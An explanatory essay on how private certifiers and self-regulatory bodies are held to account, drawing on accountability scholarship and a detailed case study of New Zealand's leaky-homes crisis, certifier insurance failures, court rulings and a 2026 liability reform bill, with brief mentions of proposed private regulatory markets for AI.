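# Who answers when a delegated regulator fails: accountability of private and self-regulatory bodies, from building certifiers to AI auditors

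## What it means for a delegated regulator to answer for its work

Regulation means setting rules for an activity, checking whether people follow them, and correcting those who do not. Governments do part of this work with their staff and hand much of the rest to others. Private companies inspect buildings and medical devices, accountancy firms audit the books of listed companies, professional bodies discipline lawyers, and an aircraft manufacturer's engineers may approve parts of a design on the state's behalf. A delegated regulator is a body outside the government department that holds a public task of setting, checking or enforcing rules, whether by law, by licence or by official recognition. Its overseer is the public body that appoints, licenses or supervises it. Many delegated regulators are certifiers, private bodies that examine a product, firm or system and declare that it meets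 a standard.

In an invented country, parliament passes a law on the safety of passenger lifts. The law creates a Lift Authority with power to license inspection companies, and every owner of a building with a lift must hire one of them once a year. A licensed company inspects the lift in an office block and passes it. Two months later the cable snaps and a visitor breaks both legs.

Power over that lift passed down a chain. Voters elected the parliament, parliament created the Authority, the Authority licensed the company, and the company judged the owner. Explanations should go back up the same chain. But the owner can point to a valid certificate, the company can reply that it followed the Authority's checklist, and the Authority can truthfully add that none of its staff ever saw the lift. The visitor hired and licensed nobody, and is part of the chain only as one voter among millions.

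### Who does the delegated work

The lift company is a licensed private certifier, a business that the state permits to check other businesses and that is funded by the fees they pay. Parliament could instead have recognised the building owners' association as a self-regulatory body, in which the members of a trade or profession write rules for themselves and discipline those who break them. Or the Authority could have authorised the owner's own maintenance engineer to sign the certificate. The engineer would then act for the state when signing, while drawing a salary from the owner.

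These choices give the overseer different powers. It can withdraw one company's licence and let the others take up the work. Withdrawing recognition from a whole profession's governing body is a much bigger step, because there is usually no other body to replace it. When the firm's own staff do the work, the overseer can cancel an individual's authorisation, but the employer still decides who gets promoted.

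Much private regulation involves no delegation from government. The legal scholar Colin Scott, in *Regulatory Capitalism, Accountability and Democracy*, mentions companies that police their suppliers through contracts, and foundations such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which businesses and campaign groups run together. He thinks it would be a pretence to treat all such power as delegated by elected governments. He also observes that people tend to value private regulation for its distance from government. Governments often choose a delegated regulator for its independence, but that independence also puts it outside much of the supervision that applies to public bodies.

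### An obligation to explain, and someone able to judge

In ordinary political speech accountability can mean almost anything admirable in an institution, from openness to good manners. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), likened the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a much narrower use. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, was writing about the European Union, but his definition fits any organisation with a public task. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being the person or body to which the actor owes an account. He breaks it into seven elements:

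1. an actor stands in some relation to a particular forum;
2. the actor must come forward, whether it wants to or not;
3. it owes the forum reasons as well as facts;
4. those reasons concern what the actor itself did;
5. the forum can put questions to it;
6. the forum can reach a verdict;
7. something may then happen to the actor, good or bad.

Any of these elements can be missing while the others are present. If the lift company sends the Authority a yearly tally of inspections and a clerk files it, the company has reported its conduct without justifying it, and nobody has asked any questions. If the Authority questions the company closely but can neither act on the answers nor report them to anyone with more power, the last element is missing.

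Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a penalty, even if no one ever imposes it, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman (an official who investigates citizens' complaints) may have no formal power to punish but can still be very effective in getting wrongs put right. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability. Much supervision of certifiers works similarly, with an inspector reporting on the certifier to an overseer that controls its licence.

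Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because a lift company that posts all its reports online has given no particular person the job of reading them, and no reader can compel it to respond. Bovens treats openness as a precondition of accountability, since forums need information, but not as accountability itself. His own evidence complicates this slightly. School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports on the internet, and he found few signs that parents responded by moving their children or complaining. Yet the heads of those schools increasingly felt that they had to justify themselves in public. Publicity can therefore create an informal obligation, although the actor largely decides how strongly to feel it.

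Control also differs from accountability. When the Lift Authority writes a longer inspection manual, it tightens its control over the companies but does not make them explain any of their inspections. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several. Scott, in an article from 2000, found the distinction less useful because a body that can call another to account nearly always has some control over it too. The distinction seems worth keeping for delegated regulators, because governments often respond to a failure by adding rules for the certifier, which can leave everyone no more answerable than before.

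### Five kinds of forum, and too many hands

Bovens identifies at least five kinds of forum that a public organisation in a democracy faces. Political forums are ministers, parliaments, voters and, informally, the press. Courts are the legal forum. Administrative forums include auditors, inspectorates and ombudsmen. Professional forums are made up of peers, for example on a disciplinary tribunal, and social forums are interest groups, customers and the wider public. Each applies its own criteria. After the accident, a parliamentary committee might ask why the Authority licensed so many companies, while a tribunal of engineers would ask whether a competent inspector would have noticed the frayed strands. One actor may have to satisfy all of these forums, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

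He thinks courts provide the least ambiguous accountability, because judges work from detailed legal standards. But when an injured person sues, the court may never examine the inspector's conduct. One consequence an actor can face is liability, a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. In a negligence claim, liability depends on a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards the particular person who was hurt. The lift company had a contract with the owner but not with the visitor. Legal systems differ on whether it owed her a duty of care, and if it did not, her claim against the company fails however careless the inspection was.

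The reverse difficulty is the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot work out whom to blame. An inspector missed the frayed cable, a manager had set a target of nine lifts a day, and someone else had drafted the checklist and since left. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to cope:

- treat the organisation as a single actor and hold it to account as a whole;
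- call the person at the top, who answers for everyone beneath;
- pick any member and hold that person responsible for the whole;
- work out what each individual did and judge each accordingly.

The second is the usual method in political life. He regards the third as barely compatible with modern ideas of guilt, except for small bodies such as cabinets, and the last as the fairest.

Delegation weakens the second method in particular, which is to call the person at the top to account. This method relies on a chain of command in which the minister can discipline the officials whose mistakes the minister answers for, but a minister does not command the staff of a private inspection company. Parliament can call the company's director, who has no obligation to appear unless the law requires it, or the minister, who can say with some justice that the decision was never the government's.

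### Three tests that can give different answers

Bovens offers three perspectives for judging whether an accountability arrangement is adequate. From the democratic perspective, it should let elected bodies monitor and change the conduct of those who exercise power on their behalf. From the constitutional perspective, it should curb corruption and the abuse of power, which requires forums with real investigative powers and sanctions strong enough to deter. From the learning perspective, it should give the actor the feedback and incentive to improve.

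A certifier can do well on one test of accountability and badly on another. Suppose the Lift Authority's auditors arrive unannounced, check the inspection company's accounts for bribes, and can cancel its licence on the spot. An inspector who sold certificates would probably not last long, so this arrangement does well on the constitutional test. But if nobody compares the certificates with later breakdowns, the company could pass the wrong cables in good faith for ten years and never find out. The opposite arrangement is just as easy to set up. Lift engineers might report every near miss to a confidential database, without anyone being named or punished, and become very good at spotting frayed cables, while neither parliament nor a court could find out who had passed what.

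Bovens's own example is the European agencies that do not answer to an elected majority. They look fairly sound constitutionally, because the Court of Justice, the European Ombudsman and the EU's anti-fraud office all scrutinise them, but their link to elected politicians is very indirect. Bovens also warns that the tests can conflict. Heavy anti-corruption control tends to make an organisation fixate on procedure and stop reflecting on whether its work achieves anything.

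He designed the tests for governments, and they don't all apply equally well to private bodies. Scott points out that only the democratic rationale suggests confining accountability to public bodies, while concerns about power and learning apply to anyone who regulates. All three apply to a delegated regulator, because at least part of its power came from a legislature. But none of them has much to do with compensation. An arrangement could pass all three tests and still leave the visitor to pay her own medical bills.

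### When the minister cannot really answer

In *Accountability in the Regulatory State* (2000), Scott attacked the assumption behind everything so far, that the chain of command works in principle and merely has gaps. Public lawyers in Britain had built their idea of accountability around ministers answering to parliament and public bodies answering to the courts. That idea depends on somebody at the centre being responsible, but Scott wrote that central responsibility is "often fictional" in a state that has spread discretion widely among distant agencies and contractors.

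British prisons gave him a good illustration. In 1993 the government separated policy, which stayed with ministers, from operations, which went to a Prison Service with its own chief executive. Ministers then had the chief executive answer parliamentary questions on "operational matters", and members of parliament complained that they could not pin responsibility on anyone. The Labour government elected in 1997 moved the answering of questions back to the minister. Parliament had regained somebody to question, but the minister was no closer to the cells. Private companies were by then running some prisons under contract, and neither their directors nor the people who ran those prisons answered directly to parliament. (Nor, Scott notes, did the governors of public prisons.)

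He argued that other forms of accountability had developed around the chain, and he described two models. He did not propose to rebuild the chain itself.

In Scott's first model, interdependence, several actors each hold something the others need, such as legal authority, information, expertise or the ability to confer legitimacy, so none can act without explaining itself to some of the others. His example is British Telecom, which the government privatised in 1984 and placed under a new regulator, OFTEL. BT then answered to OFTEL, its shareholders and its customers instead of to parliament through a minister. BT, its competitors, ministers, auditors and the courts all scrutinised OFTEL in turn, and if a company refused a change to its licence, OFTEL had to put the proposal to a separate competition body. Scott compares the result to a servo-mechanism, a device that holds itself steady through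 opposing forces. He considers this day-to-day accountability more intense than what parliament usually achieved.

The second model is redundancy, in which several forums oversee the same conduct so that if one fails, another may still catch the problem. A contracted-out prison answered to the courts, the National Audit Office, the prisons inspectorate, an ombudsman and lay visitors, just as a public prison did. It also had a Controller, an official the Prison Service stationed inside the prison to monitor the contract, with the power to impose formal penalties for breaches. Critics feared that Controllers would come to sympathise with the managers they worked beside every day. Scott replied that one of the other forums would probably notice if they did.

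That "probably" depends on the forums failing independently. Suppose two inspectors each miss one dangerous lift in ten. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. If both rely on the same maintenance log, and all their mistakes come from false entries in it, they miss the same lifts, and the second inspector catches none that the first missed. Scott concedes that successfully hidden information can defeat several parts of a network at once, and that nobody knows how to calculate how much redundancy is enough. Under interdependence, a powerful firm or group of firms may come to dominate the whole arrangement.

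His examples should also be treated with some caution. BT was a very large company facing a well-staffed public regulator and rivals with the money and motive to complain. A small inspection company whose customers are content and whose mistakes stay hidden in lift shafts has no comparable scrutiny, so someone would have to create the interdependence that already existed around BT.

### Audiences that want different things

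The state was still near the centre of Scott's networks. Julia Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008) considers regimes with many centres, where the state is one source of authority among several or plays no part. Her examples include the Equator Principles, under which banks financing dams and pipelines require borrowers to meet environmental and social standards. When she wrote, the banks regulated both their borrowers and themselves, and no organisation was responsible for issuing, interpreting or revising the principles.

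Black, a professor of law, sorts the difficulties of such regimes into four kinds. Coordination is hard because there may be nobody whose job is to give a lead interpretation of the rules. It is unclear which rules count as law. Representation is disputed because no obvious electorate exists. And people disagree about what the regime is for. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, then made up of banking supervisors from the G10 group of rich countries, faced the problem of representation. Its members each answered to a national government, but the committee wanted its standards to apply in countries that had no seat on it.

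Several audiences judge a delegated regulator at once, and they often make demands that it cannot meet together. Black studied legitimacy, which is roughly whether the people concerned accept a body's right to regulate, and how regulators respond when such demands conflict. In her view, regulators may actively try to shape what others think of them, and giving an account can itself change an organisation, so that satisfying one audience alters its ability to satisfy the next.

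In the lift example, tenants may want inspectors with no ties to the building trade, while engineers respect only inspectors who have spent years in it. A company that replaces its experienced inspectors with outsiders therefore gains legitimacy with tenants but loses it with engineers. Black argues that bodies without a legal mandate especially need legitimacy, because they have to persuade people to comply without state power to fall back on. Licensed certifiers are partly protected from this problem because the law requires owners to hire an inspector. But owners choose which one, so the company has more to lose by offending them than any other group.

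Black acknowledges that she offers no general solution. She thought it was a mistake to keep designing reforms before understanding how regulators react when asked to account for their work. The warning is fair, but it leaves open what an overseer should do in the meantime.

### What sort of rule the certifier checks

A forum can judge a certifier only against some standard, and *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May 2004) distinguishes three kinds. A prescriptive rule specifies materials or methods. It might require a lift to hang from steel cable of a stated grade and thickness. A performance-based rule sets a threshold for acceptable results and a means of verifying them. It might require the cable to hold a set multiple of the full load but let the owner choose the material. A management-based (or system-based) rule requires the firm to run a process for finding and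 correcting faults, and the checker examines that process.

Each type of rule makes a different account possible. With a prescriptive rule, checker and forum can both measure the cable, so they can quickly settle whether the inspector did the job. May reviews complaints that such rules are too rigid. Critics called them unreasonable, too narrow and expensive to follow, and accused inspectors of enforcing them capriciously. Prescriptive rules also create a less obvious accountability problem, since an inspector who measured the right cable has a complete defence even if the lift fell because of a part the rule-writers had never thought about.

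Performance rules give firms room to innovate, but the checker has to judge whether an unfamiliar solution will work, perhaps for decades. May reviewed the literature and expected inspectors to be less consistent, outcomes to be less predictable for firms and, quite possibly, enforcement to cost government more. His main evidence was New Zealand's leaking houses, where neither local councils nor private certifiers could reliably judge how new wall claddings would perform.

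Management-based rules move the certifier even further from the harm. An inspector who checks a maintenance programme may never look at a cable. May found that it was difficult to link standards to causes in American food safety, where the rules mixed performance and management requirements. In nuclear power, which used a similar mixture, safety outcomes themselves were hard to measure. Reactor accidents are so rare that a plant with a poor safety system may still have an excellent record by luck.

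In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, May (2007) returned to these sectors and found that accountability fell short at several levels under the newer kinds of rule. He concluded that such shortfalls can undermine regulation and open the way to "subtle forms of regulatory capture". He worked from official documents and other secondary sources, and his cases are not a controlled comparison, since New Zealand loosened its rules and let private certifiers compete in the same reform. The cases do establish that the wording of a rule partly determines whether anyone can later show that the checker failed.

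### Capture, and the customer who pays

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates instead of the public's. A vague standard is enough to start it, even without bribery. An inspector who must decide whether a firm's novel design is "adequate" will naturally ask the firm's own employees, because they understand the design best.

*Evaluating the Performance and Accountability of Regulators* (Scott, 2013) describes the official inquiry into Ireland's banking collapse, which found that the Financial Regulator, a public body, had been too deferential to the banks. When junior staff made intrusive demands, the banks went to senior regulators, and the demands lapsed. The inquiry also found that the regulator had focused more on processes than on outcomes. Scott sees a general weakness here, because most accountability, even broadly understood, consists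 of checking whether a regulator followed its procedures, spent its money properly and stayed within its powers. A captured regulator can pass all of these checks, and the harder question of whether its regulation worked comes up less often.

Private certifiers also commonly face pressure from the client-pays model, in which the party being checked chooses and pays its checker. A lift inspection company that fails a lift risks losing that owner's fee next year and, once word gets round, other owners' fees too. Standards can fall even if no company consciously lowers its own, because owners will drift towards the companies that give them least trouble and the strict ones will shrink. May saw something like this in New Zealand, where developers could choose between the council and a private certifier, and described the result as a race to the bottom in approval standards. Recent proposals for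 a regulatory market in artificial intelligence include the same payment link, since firms would have to buy oversight from competing private regulators licensed by government.

This arrangement can reasonably be defended because the firms that create a risk, rather than taxpayers, pay to have it checked, and competition may keep inspections quick and cheap. Reputation can also encourage certifiers to be strict if firms want certificates to impress people who can tell a good certifier from a bad one, since a certificate known to be worthless would not impress them. But if a firm wants a certificate only because the law requires one, and the people at risk are visitors who never see it, the cheapest valid certificate is enough.

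Capture and client payment are separate problems, although they often occur together. The Irish regulator deferred to banks even though they had not chosen it from among competing regulators. Ending the financial tie between a regulator and the firm it checks would not reduce the influence of familiarity or of dependence on the firm's knowledge.

### If everyone is watching

Critics of Scott's networks can say that overlapping forums let everybody deflect criticism by pointing to another forum. His own article contains their best example. BT went to court to stop OFTEL from giving itself new powers over anti-competitive conduct, and lost. A parliamentary committee then objected that those powers would make the head of OFTEL "prosecutor, judge and jury". The regulator replied that the judges, the people who mattered, had already settled the issue. By Scott's account, this ended the committee's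 challenge. But the regulator had used a ruling that the powers were lawful to deflect an objection that may well have been about whether they were wise.

Bovens writes of accountability excesses, in which mechanisms pile up and become dysfunctional, as well as deficits. The danger is probably greater for a delegated regulator than for a ministry. Each forum can reasonably assume that another has the main responsibility, so the professional body leaves matters to the licensing authority, the authority waits for the court, and the court defers to the professional body's expertise.

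The reply to critics who would replace the network with a single line of command is that, if central responsibility was fictional, this would restore little more than the fiction. Scott argues that tension between forums is unavoidable and that reformers should use it, adjusting the balance where a regime has gone too far in one direction. This need not mean adding another inspector. If prisons were saving money at the expense of decent treatment, he would consider changing the financial incentives, or giving prisoners easier access to complaints bodies and the courts, before strengthening the inspectorate. For the lifts, the equivalent would be to let the Authority assign inspectors to buildings, so that owners could no longer choose a lenient one.

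This is persuasive about prevention, provided that the forums have separate sources of information and at least one of them can act alone. It is much weaker once the harm has happened. Five overseers with partial responsibility may well spot a bad inspector sooner than one would. But the visitor with the broken legs needs a particular defendant who owed her a duty and can pay, and neither interdependence nor redundancy guarantees that she will have one.

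### Six questions

When lawyers and political scientists examine an accountability arrangement, they usually ask who answers, to whom, for what, by what process, against which standards and with what effect. Black gives this as the standard list. For delegated regulators, it helps to ask more bluntly who pays whom, as well as who has to explain their actions to whom.

1. **Who appoints the delegated regulator?** Often two parties do. The overseer admits a certifier to the market and the client then picks one from those admitted, so a certifier can depend on the client's goodwill even though it holds its licence from the state.

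2. **Who pays it?** The fee may come from the party under inspection, from a levy on the whole industry or from public funds. The sharpest conflict arises where the same party both chooses and pays.

3. **Who can see its work?** A certificate reveals only the conclusion. Somebody has to be able to open the file behind it and, better still, to look again at the lift, or every forum will share the certifier's blind spots.

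4. **Who can punish it?** The power has to be usable. An overseer that relies on three companies to inspect every lift in the country will hesitate to close one of them.

5. **Who compensates the injured?** A fine goes to the treasury and a lost licence pays no medical bills. Compensation depends on whether the certifier owed the victim a duty of care, and then on whether it has insurance or assets when the judgment arrives.

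6. **Who answers for the overseer?** The Lift Authority wrote the checklist, licensed the company and decided how often to look over its shoulder. If the minister can call all of that operational, and the Authority can say that it only licensed the people who did the inspecting, then parliament has delegated the explaining along with the work.

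## New Zealand's private building certifiers: who paid when they closed

Until the late 1980s, each New Zealand council prescribed how to build a house in its own by-laws and sent an inspector, typically a retired builder, to check the work. The Building Act 1991 replaced the by-laws with a performance-based national code and let private certifiers compete with the councils for inspection work. According to *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* (Easton, 2010), the code required the structure to last 50 years, the cladding to last 15, and walls and roofs to keep water out, but let the builder decide how to meet these requirements. Graham Lee, the minister in charge of the bill and a former builder, thought the private inspectors were its most important element.

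A certifier needed approval from the Building Industry Authority (BIA), the small public body that set minimum standards for the industry. Once approved, it earned its income from fees paid by owners and developers, who could take their business to another certifier or to the council. The Act also made approval conditional on ten years' insurance cover, which was sensible because a building can take years to go wrong and a small inspection company may own little more than a few trucks and computers. Some certifiers told the journalist Andrew Laxon, for a report in early 2003, that they had been doing half the country's inspections before their troubles began.

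### Why the houses rotted

The typical leaky home had seamless plaster-style walls, a flat roof and very small eaves. Water got in at the joints around windows and balconies, often because the builder had left out or misplaced the flashings, the strips that steer water away from a joint. With no drainage cavity behind the cladding, the water stayed against the timber frame. A 1995 change to the timber standard had let builders use untreated pine frames. Treatment was meant to keep out borer, a wood-eating insect, and the people who dropped it had not realised that it also helped seal the wood against water.

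Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, stress that the industry adopted the new style and the untreated timber at different times and for unrelated reasons. Each change removed a safeguard, and hardly anyone foresaw what would happen once they were all gone.

In February 2002 the BIA appointed a group under Don Hunn to investigate. *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies* (Mosley, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that builders sometimes left out proper flashings and a way for wet walls to drain and dry, although builders agreed that neither precaution would have added much to the price. A large site could have more than 50 subcontractors, and the inquiry heard that on many projects nobody took overall responsibility any more, a clear example of the problem of many hands. The inquiry also criticised the BIA, which had commissioned the report, and called for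 it to do more of its own research on weathertightness. Overall, the inquiry found a lack of accountability throughout the industry. It also thought that the courts tended to "dump most of the responsibility on the building inspector", and that this misrepresented how buildings go wrong.

It is hard to tell how much of the blame belongs to the private certifiers. They missed faults that a competent inspector should have caught. Mosley describes 61 townhouses in Mount Albert, Auckland, built around 2000, where private inspectors acting for the council failed to notice wrongly installed flashings. But the certifiers had not relaxed the timber standard or designed the cladding. Rose McLaughlan, who ran the certification firm A1 Certifiers, complained to Laxon that inspectors all over the country relied on appraisal certificates from the national building research association, and that the approved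 products were failing anyway.

Council inspectors passed leaky houses too. Mosley blames councils for issuing consents on deficient drawings and for certifying houses before finishing their inspections. According to Easton, Canada had a similar wave of leaks slightly earlier, which also points to design and materials as causes. The race to the bottom that May described probably made things worse, but measuring by how much would require comparing similar houses passed by councils and by certifiers.

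### A1 Certifiers loses its insurance

A1 was the second-largest certifier in Auckland. It had taken on 5,500 jobs worth NZ$800 million, and 2,500 of them were still under construction when the BIA cancelled its approval in October 2002. All 13 staff lost their jobs. McLaughlan sold the company's assets, including the first-aid kits, to repay clients whose inspections it could no longer complete.

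The BIA acted because A1 had no insurance. McLaughlan had no relevant claims against her, but every insurer she tried, in New Zealand and overseas, refused her professional indemnity cover, which pays for losses caused by a professional's careless work. They judged her a bad long-term risk because her firm had inspected so many buildings of the leak-prone type. The insurer Lumley General wrote that it could not quantify the risk for certifiers and would therefore cover none of them. Other professionals could choose to carry on uninsured, but the law required certifiers to have insurance and gave the BIA no discretion to make exceptions.

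Other insurers still offered policies, but with new exclusions for leaks. Scoop's *Make Or Break Decision Expected From BIA* reported in November 2002 that the BIA would not renew approvals on those terms, so more firms would close as their policies expired. The mayor of Manukau, a city in the Auckland region, brought certifiers, builders and council staff together to draft an exclusion that both the insurers and the BIA might accept. The councils had a strong motive to help because the Act obliged them to take over any work a certifier handed back. Auckland's largest firm, Approved Building Certifiers, had warned the government that its closure would return more than 15,000 inspections on over 3,000 sites to councils.

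QBE, the last insurer left in the market, then offered to keep covering its existing clients, but not for developments of more than two units or, in effect, for houses with seamless plaster-style cladding. Laxon reports that the restrictions applied retrospectively, so many houses that certifiers had passed five years earlier also lost their cover. The new terms avoided the sweeping wording that had led the BIA to close A1. But they allowed a certifier to hold a valid approval backed by insurance that excluded the houses most likely to leak, even though the condition in the Act was meant to ensure that somebody could pay for such houses.

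Even so, the restrictions forced many certifiers out. Approved Building Certifiers lost 40 per cent of its business to the councils, and firms in Rotorua and Whangarei shut down. By early 2003 the certifiers' share of inspections had fallen to about a quarter.

Insurers, who had their own money at stake, arguably did the job the overseer should have done. When they stopped covering a type of wall, certifiers stopped approving it. A builders' association whose insurer had abandoned its guarantee scheme found a new underwriter only after it clamped down on risky combinations, such as seamless plaster over untreated timber. But this pressure came about a decade after the Act, and it did not distinguish between good firms and bad ones. McLaughlan's clean record did not help her, because the insurers were leaving the whole class of business. Any licensing scheme that makes insurance compulsory,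 as some proposals for AI developers do, gives insurers a similar power to close the scheme down.

### Who received the bill

The councils took over A1's 2,500 unfinished jobs and could be among those sued if the houses leaked. New Zealand's courts had held in *Invercargill City Council v Hamlin*, which reached the Privy Council in 1996, that a council owes homeowners a duty of care. The Supreme Court of New Zealand started from that duty in *Body Corp No 207624 v North Shore City Council*, a dispute over a 23-storey building of hotel rooms and penthouses.

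How much a council then pays depends on joint and several liability. Under this rule, when several parties carelessly cause the same loss, the injured person can recover all of it from any one of them.

Suppose that repairs to a leaky house cost $300,000, and a court finds the builder 60 per cent responsible, the certifier 20 per cent and the council 20 per cent. If all three are solvent, they end up paying $180,000, $60,000 and $60,000 respectively. If the builder's company no longer exists and the certifier has closed with no assets or insurance, the owner can still collect the full $300,000 from the council. The council has a legal right to recover $240,000 from the other two, but neither can pay.

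Councils across the country ended up with most of the cost because, as Zuccollo and Hensen explain, builders and architects had traded as limited companies, many of which had disappeared within ten years. A council cannot wind itself up and start again under another name, so its ratepayers paid.

Owners of the roughly 3,000 jobs that A1 had already finished were in a weaker position, because A1 had signed off those houses and the council could say that it had merely accepted the certificates. The Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Peter Hardie McNamara and Anor v Auckland City Council* concerns owners who tried to hold the council liable anyway. A public register kept by the BIA listed what each certifier had authority to approve, and the owners argued that the council should have accepted only certificates within those limits. The High Court was willing to let the claim proceed, but the Court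 of Appeal struck it out, holding that the council did not owe the owners such a duty. When a certifier closed, the cost could therefore fall on ratepayers if the house was half built and on the owner if it was complete.

Owners also cannot sue anyone more than ten years after the careless act. Easton asks what would happen if cladding that the code expected to last 15 years fell off after 14, and thinks the designers of the code gave the question little thought. At Mount Albert the defects came to light in 2024, about 24 years after construction. A unit there that might once have sold for $850,000 sold for about $420,000. Mosley estimates the loss across the complex at $26.2 million, assuming all 61 units lost as much value as that one. He estimates repairs at $12.2 million to $18.3 million. The owners have no legal remedy, and he proposes a special tribunal that could set the time limit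 aside.

The usual estimate of the national cost of leaky buildings is NZ$11.3 billion. The accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers produced it in 2009 for the government's building department, in 2008 dollars and based on 42,000 affected buildings. Mosley also mentions an estimate of $23 billion for 89,000 buildings, and Easton mentions one of $33 billion for 110,000 dwellings at $300,000 each. The estimates differ almost entirely in how many buildings they count as leaky, since all three work out at roughly $260,000 to $300,000 a building. None of the estimates isolates the cost of private certification, because they include houses that councils inspected.

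Another economist, Brent Layton, questioned whether the reform had done any overall harm. Zuccollo and Hensen summarise his rough calculation, which converted the liability estimates into a net cost of about $1.4 billion in 1991 values. He estimated that the gains would have covered this cost if the new code had raised productivity by 1.8 per cent a year, but he did not show that it had. His calculation is still a reason to doubt that a very large repair bill proves the whole reform was a mistake. But overall gains would not necessarily have compensated the families whose houses were rotting, and Zuccollo and Hensen accept that the Act's main weakness was that it had no plan for large losses concentrated on a few people.

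A public Building Performance Guarantee Corporation protected buyers of new houses until the government shut it down in 1987. In 1990 the commission that designed the new building regime proposed creating a similar body, but Parliament passed the Act without one. Twenty years later the central government subsidised repairs in return for owners giving up their claims against the Crown and the councils. Zuccollo and Hensen worry that this created moral hazard, where people take more risks because they expect someone else to absorb the losses.

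### The overseer in court

Only the BIA had approved the certifiers, and by 2005 the Crown had inherited its liabilities, so a successful claim against it would certainly have been paid. The owners of Sacramento, a leaking complex of 153 units, tried to bring one. The Court of Appeal's *Attorney-General v Body Corporate 200200* (2005) dealt with three alleged duties:

- to take care in preparing a document called an acceptable solution, which sets out one approved way of meeting the code
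- to take care in reviewing the work of the building certifier
- to take care over the certifier's insurance arrangements

The last two cover much of what an overseer of private certifiers should do. The case depended on proximity, meaning whether the relationship was close enough to create a duty of care. The NZ Herald reported that the BIA's lawyer told the court the authority had only 13 staff, that it set minimum standards and did not exist to protect consumers, and that the councils were the main regulators. The owners' lawyer replied that Parliament had created the authority to provide safeguards.

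On 1 December 2005 five judges unanimously struck out every claim against the Crown, including the parts the High Court had allowed to proceed. Because the claims were struck out before trial, no court decided whether the BIA had been careless. According to Mondaq's *NZ local government bulletin* (2005), the repair bill at Sacramento was $20 million, and the ruling left little prospect of making the Crown pay in almost 4,000 other leaky-building claims.

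There are reasons to sympathise with the court's decision, since a duty to every homeowner would have been a heavy burden for an office of 13 people and would have made taxpayers insure the whole building industry. But the argument that councils were the prime regulators is much less convincing where an owner had hired a certifier instead of the council, because no council had approved that certifier and the owner could hardly audit it.

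A council also failed to hold the BIA liable. In 1995 the BIA reported on whether North Shore City Council's procedures were good enough to check buildings against the code. After a development called The Grange leaked, the council argued that the BIA should have spotted the deficiencies in those procedures and had owed it a duty of care. New Zealand's Supreme Court dismissed the council's appeal in *North Shore City Council v The Attorney-General* (2012). This left the council open to claims from homeowners for missing builders' mistakes, with no claim of its own against the BIA for missing the deficiencies in its procedures.

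### What replaced the certifiers, and CodeMark

Parliament passed a new Building Act in 2004, with more prescriptive standards. Private certification survived for building products under a voluntary scheme called CodeMark. An accredited company certifies that a product, such as a cladding panel, meets the code when a builder uses it as the certificate specifies. The body issuing the building consent must accept that certificate. CodeMark addresses McLaughlan's complaint that inspectors had to trust other people's approvals of cladding, but inspectors must still trust an approval, now from a different certifier.

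CertMark, one of the product certifiers, later left the scheme. When A1 closed, a council could send its own inspector to a half-built house, but it would find it much harder to repeat a product certifier's assessment of a panel. Panels already installed also stay in place, regardless of who is still accountable for them.

### The Building Amendment Bill

New Zealand's *Building Amendment Bill*, which passed its first reading on 2 July 2026, would replace joint and several liability with proportionate liability in building cases. Each party would pay only for its own share of the fault, even if another party had gone out of business. In the example of the $300,000 repair, the council would pay $60,000, and the owner would have to cover the other $240,000, which the council must pay under current law.

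The Law Commission, an official body that reviews New Zealand's laws, pointed out in 2014 that no defendant pays anything until a court finds that it materially caused the loss. So Chris Penk, then the responsible minister, was not quite right when he said in the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026) that councils had been paying for "defects they did not cause". The councils' real grievance is that they pay far more than their share.

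The commission had considered and rejected proportionate liability in 1998 and again in 2014, after the leaky homes. *Risk, liability and insurance in the building sector*, from MBIE, the ministry responsible for building, summarises the reasoning. When one party cannot pay its share, somebody else must bear it, and the commission preferred that to be another wrongdoer rather than a blameless homeowner. It found no sound evidence that proportionate liability makes people behave more efficiently. Experience in Australia suggested that it could make cases more expensive, since the court has to assess everyone's relative fault. To ease the burden on councils, the commission recommended capping their liability and working on a guarantee scheme for homes. The government of the day agreed to keep joint and several liability.

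Supporters of the change say councils are slow and defensive because they fear having to pay for everyone. Penk's successor, in the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026), argued that people in the industry too often make decisions to limit their liability when they should be managing the risk. The commission had accepted that joint and several liability could worsen such caution, but thought the caution had other causes too.

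The bill would require insurance to cover the gap it would leave for homeowners. Most new homes, and renovations worth $100,000 or more, would need a warranty covering all defects for at least one year and structural defects for ten. Architects, engineers and other design professionals would have to carry professional indemnity insurance. It is uncertain how well this would work for a leaky house. The minimum warranty would cover a leak that appears in the sixth year only if it counts as a structural defect, and much of the detail is left to later regulations.

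The larger uncertainty is whether anyone will sell the warranties. MBIE had earlier said New Zealand had no market in building warranty insurance. interest.co.nz's *Mandatory home warranties* quotes a manager at the ministry who saw "positive signs" of new competition, including interest from Australia. Under the bill, if insurers withdraw or cover becomes too expensive, the government could suspend either requirement for up to two years at a time and extend the suspension repeatedly. Building could then continue, which would avoid the sudden closures of 2002. But the bill's explanatory note describes no power to restore joint and several liability during a suspension. An owner whose builder failed could then have no warranty and no council obliged to pay the builder's share.

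The bill would also let councils transfer their consenting work to private bodies. If such a body could no longer do the work, the council would have to take it back, much as Auckland's councils took over A1's jobs. The new insurance requirement for designers would not apply to people who inspect buildings or issue consents on behalf of a council or consent body.

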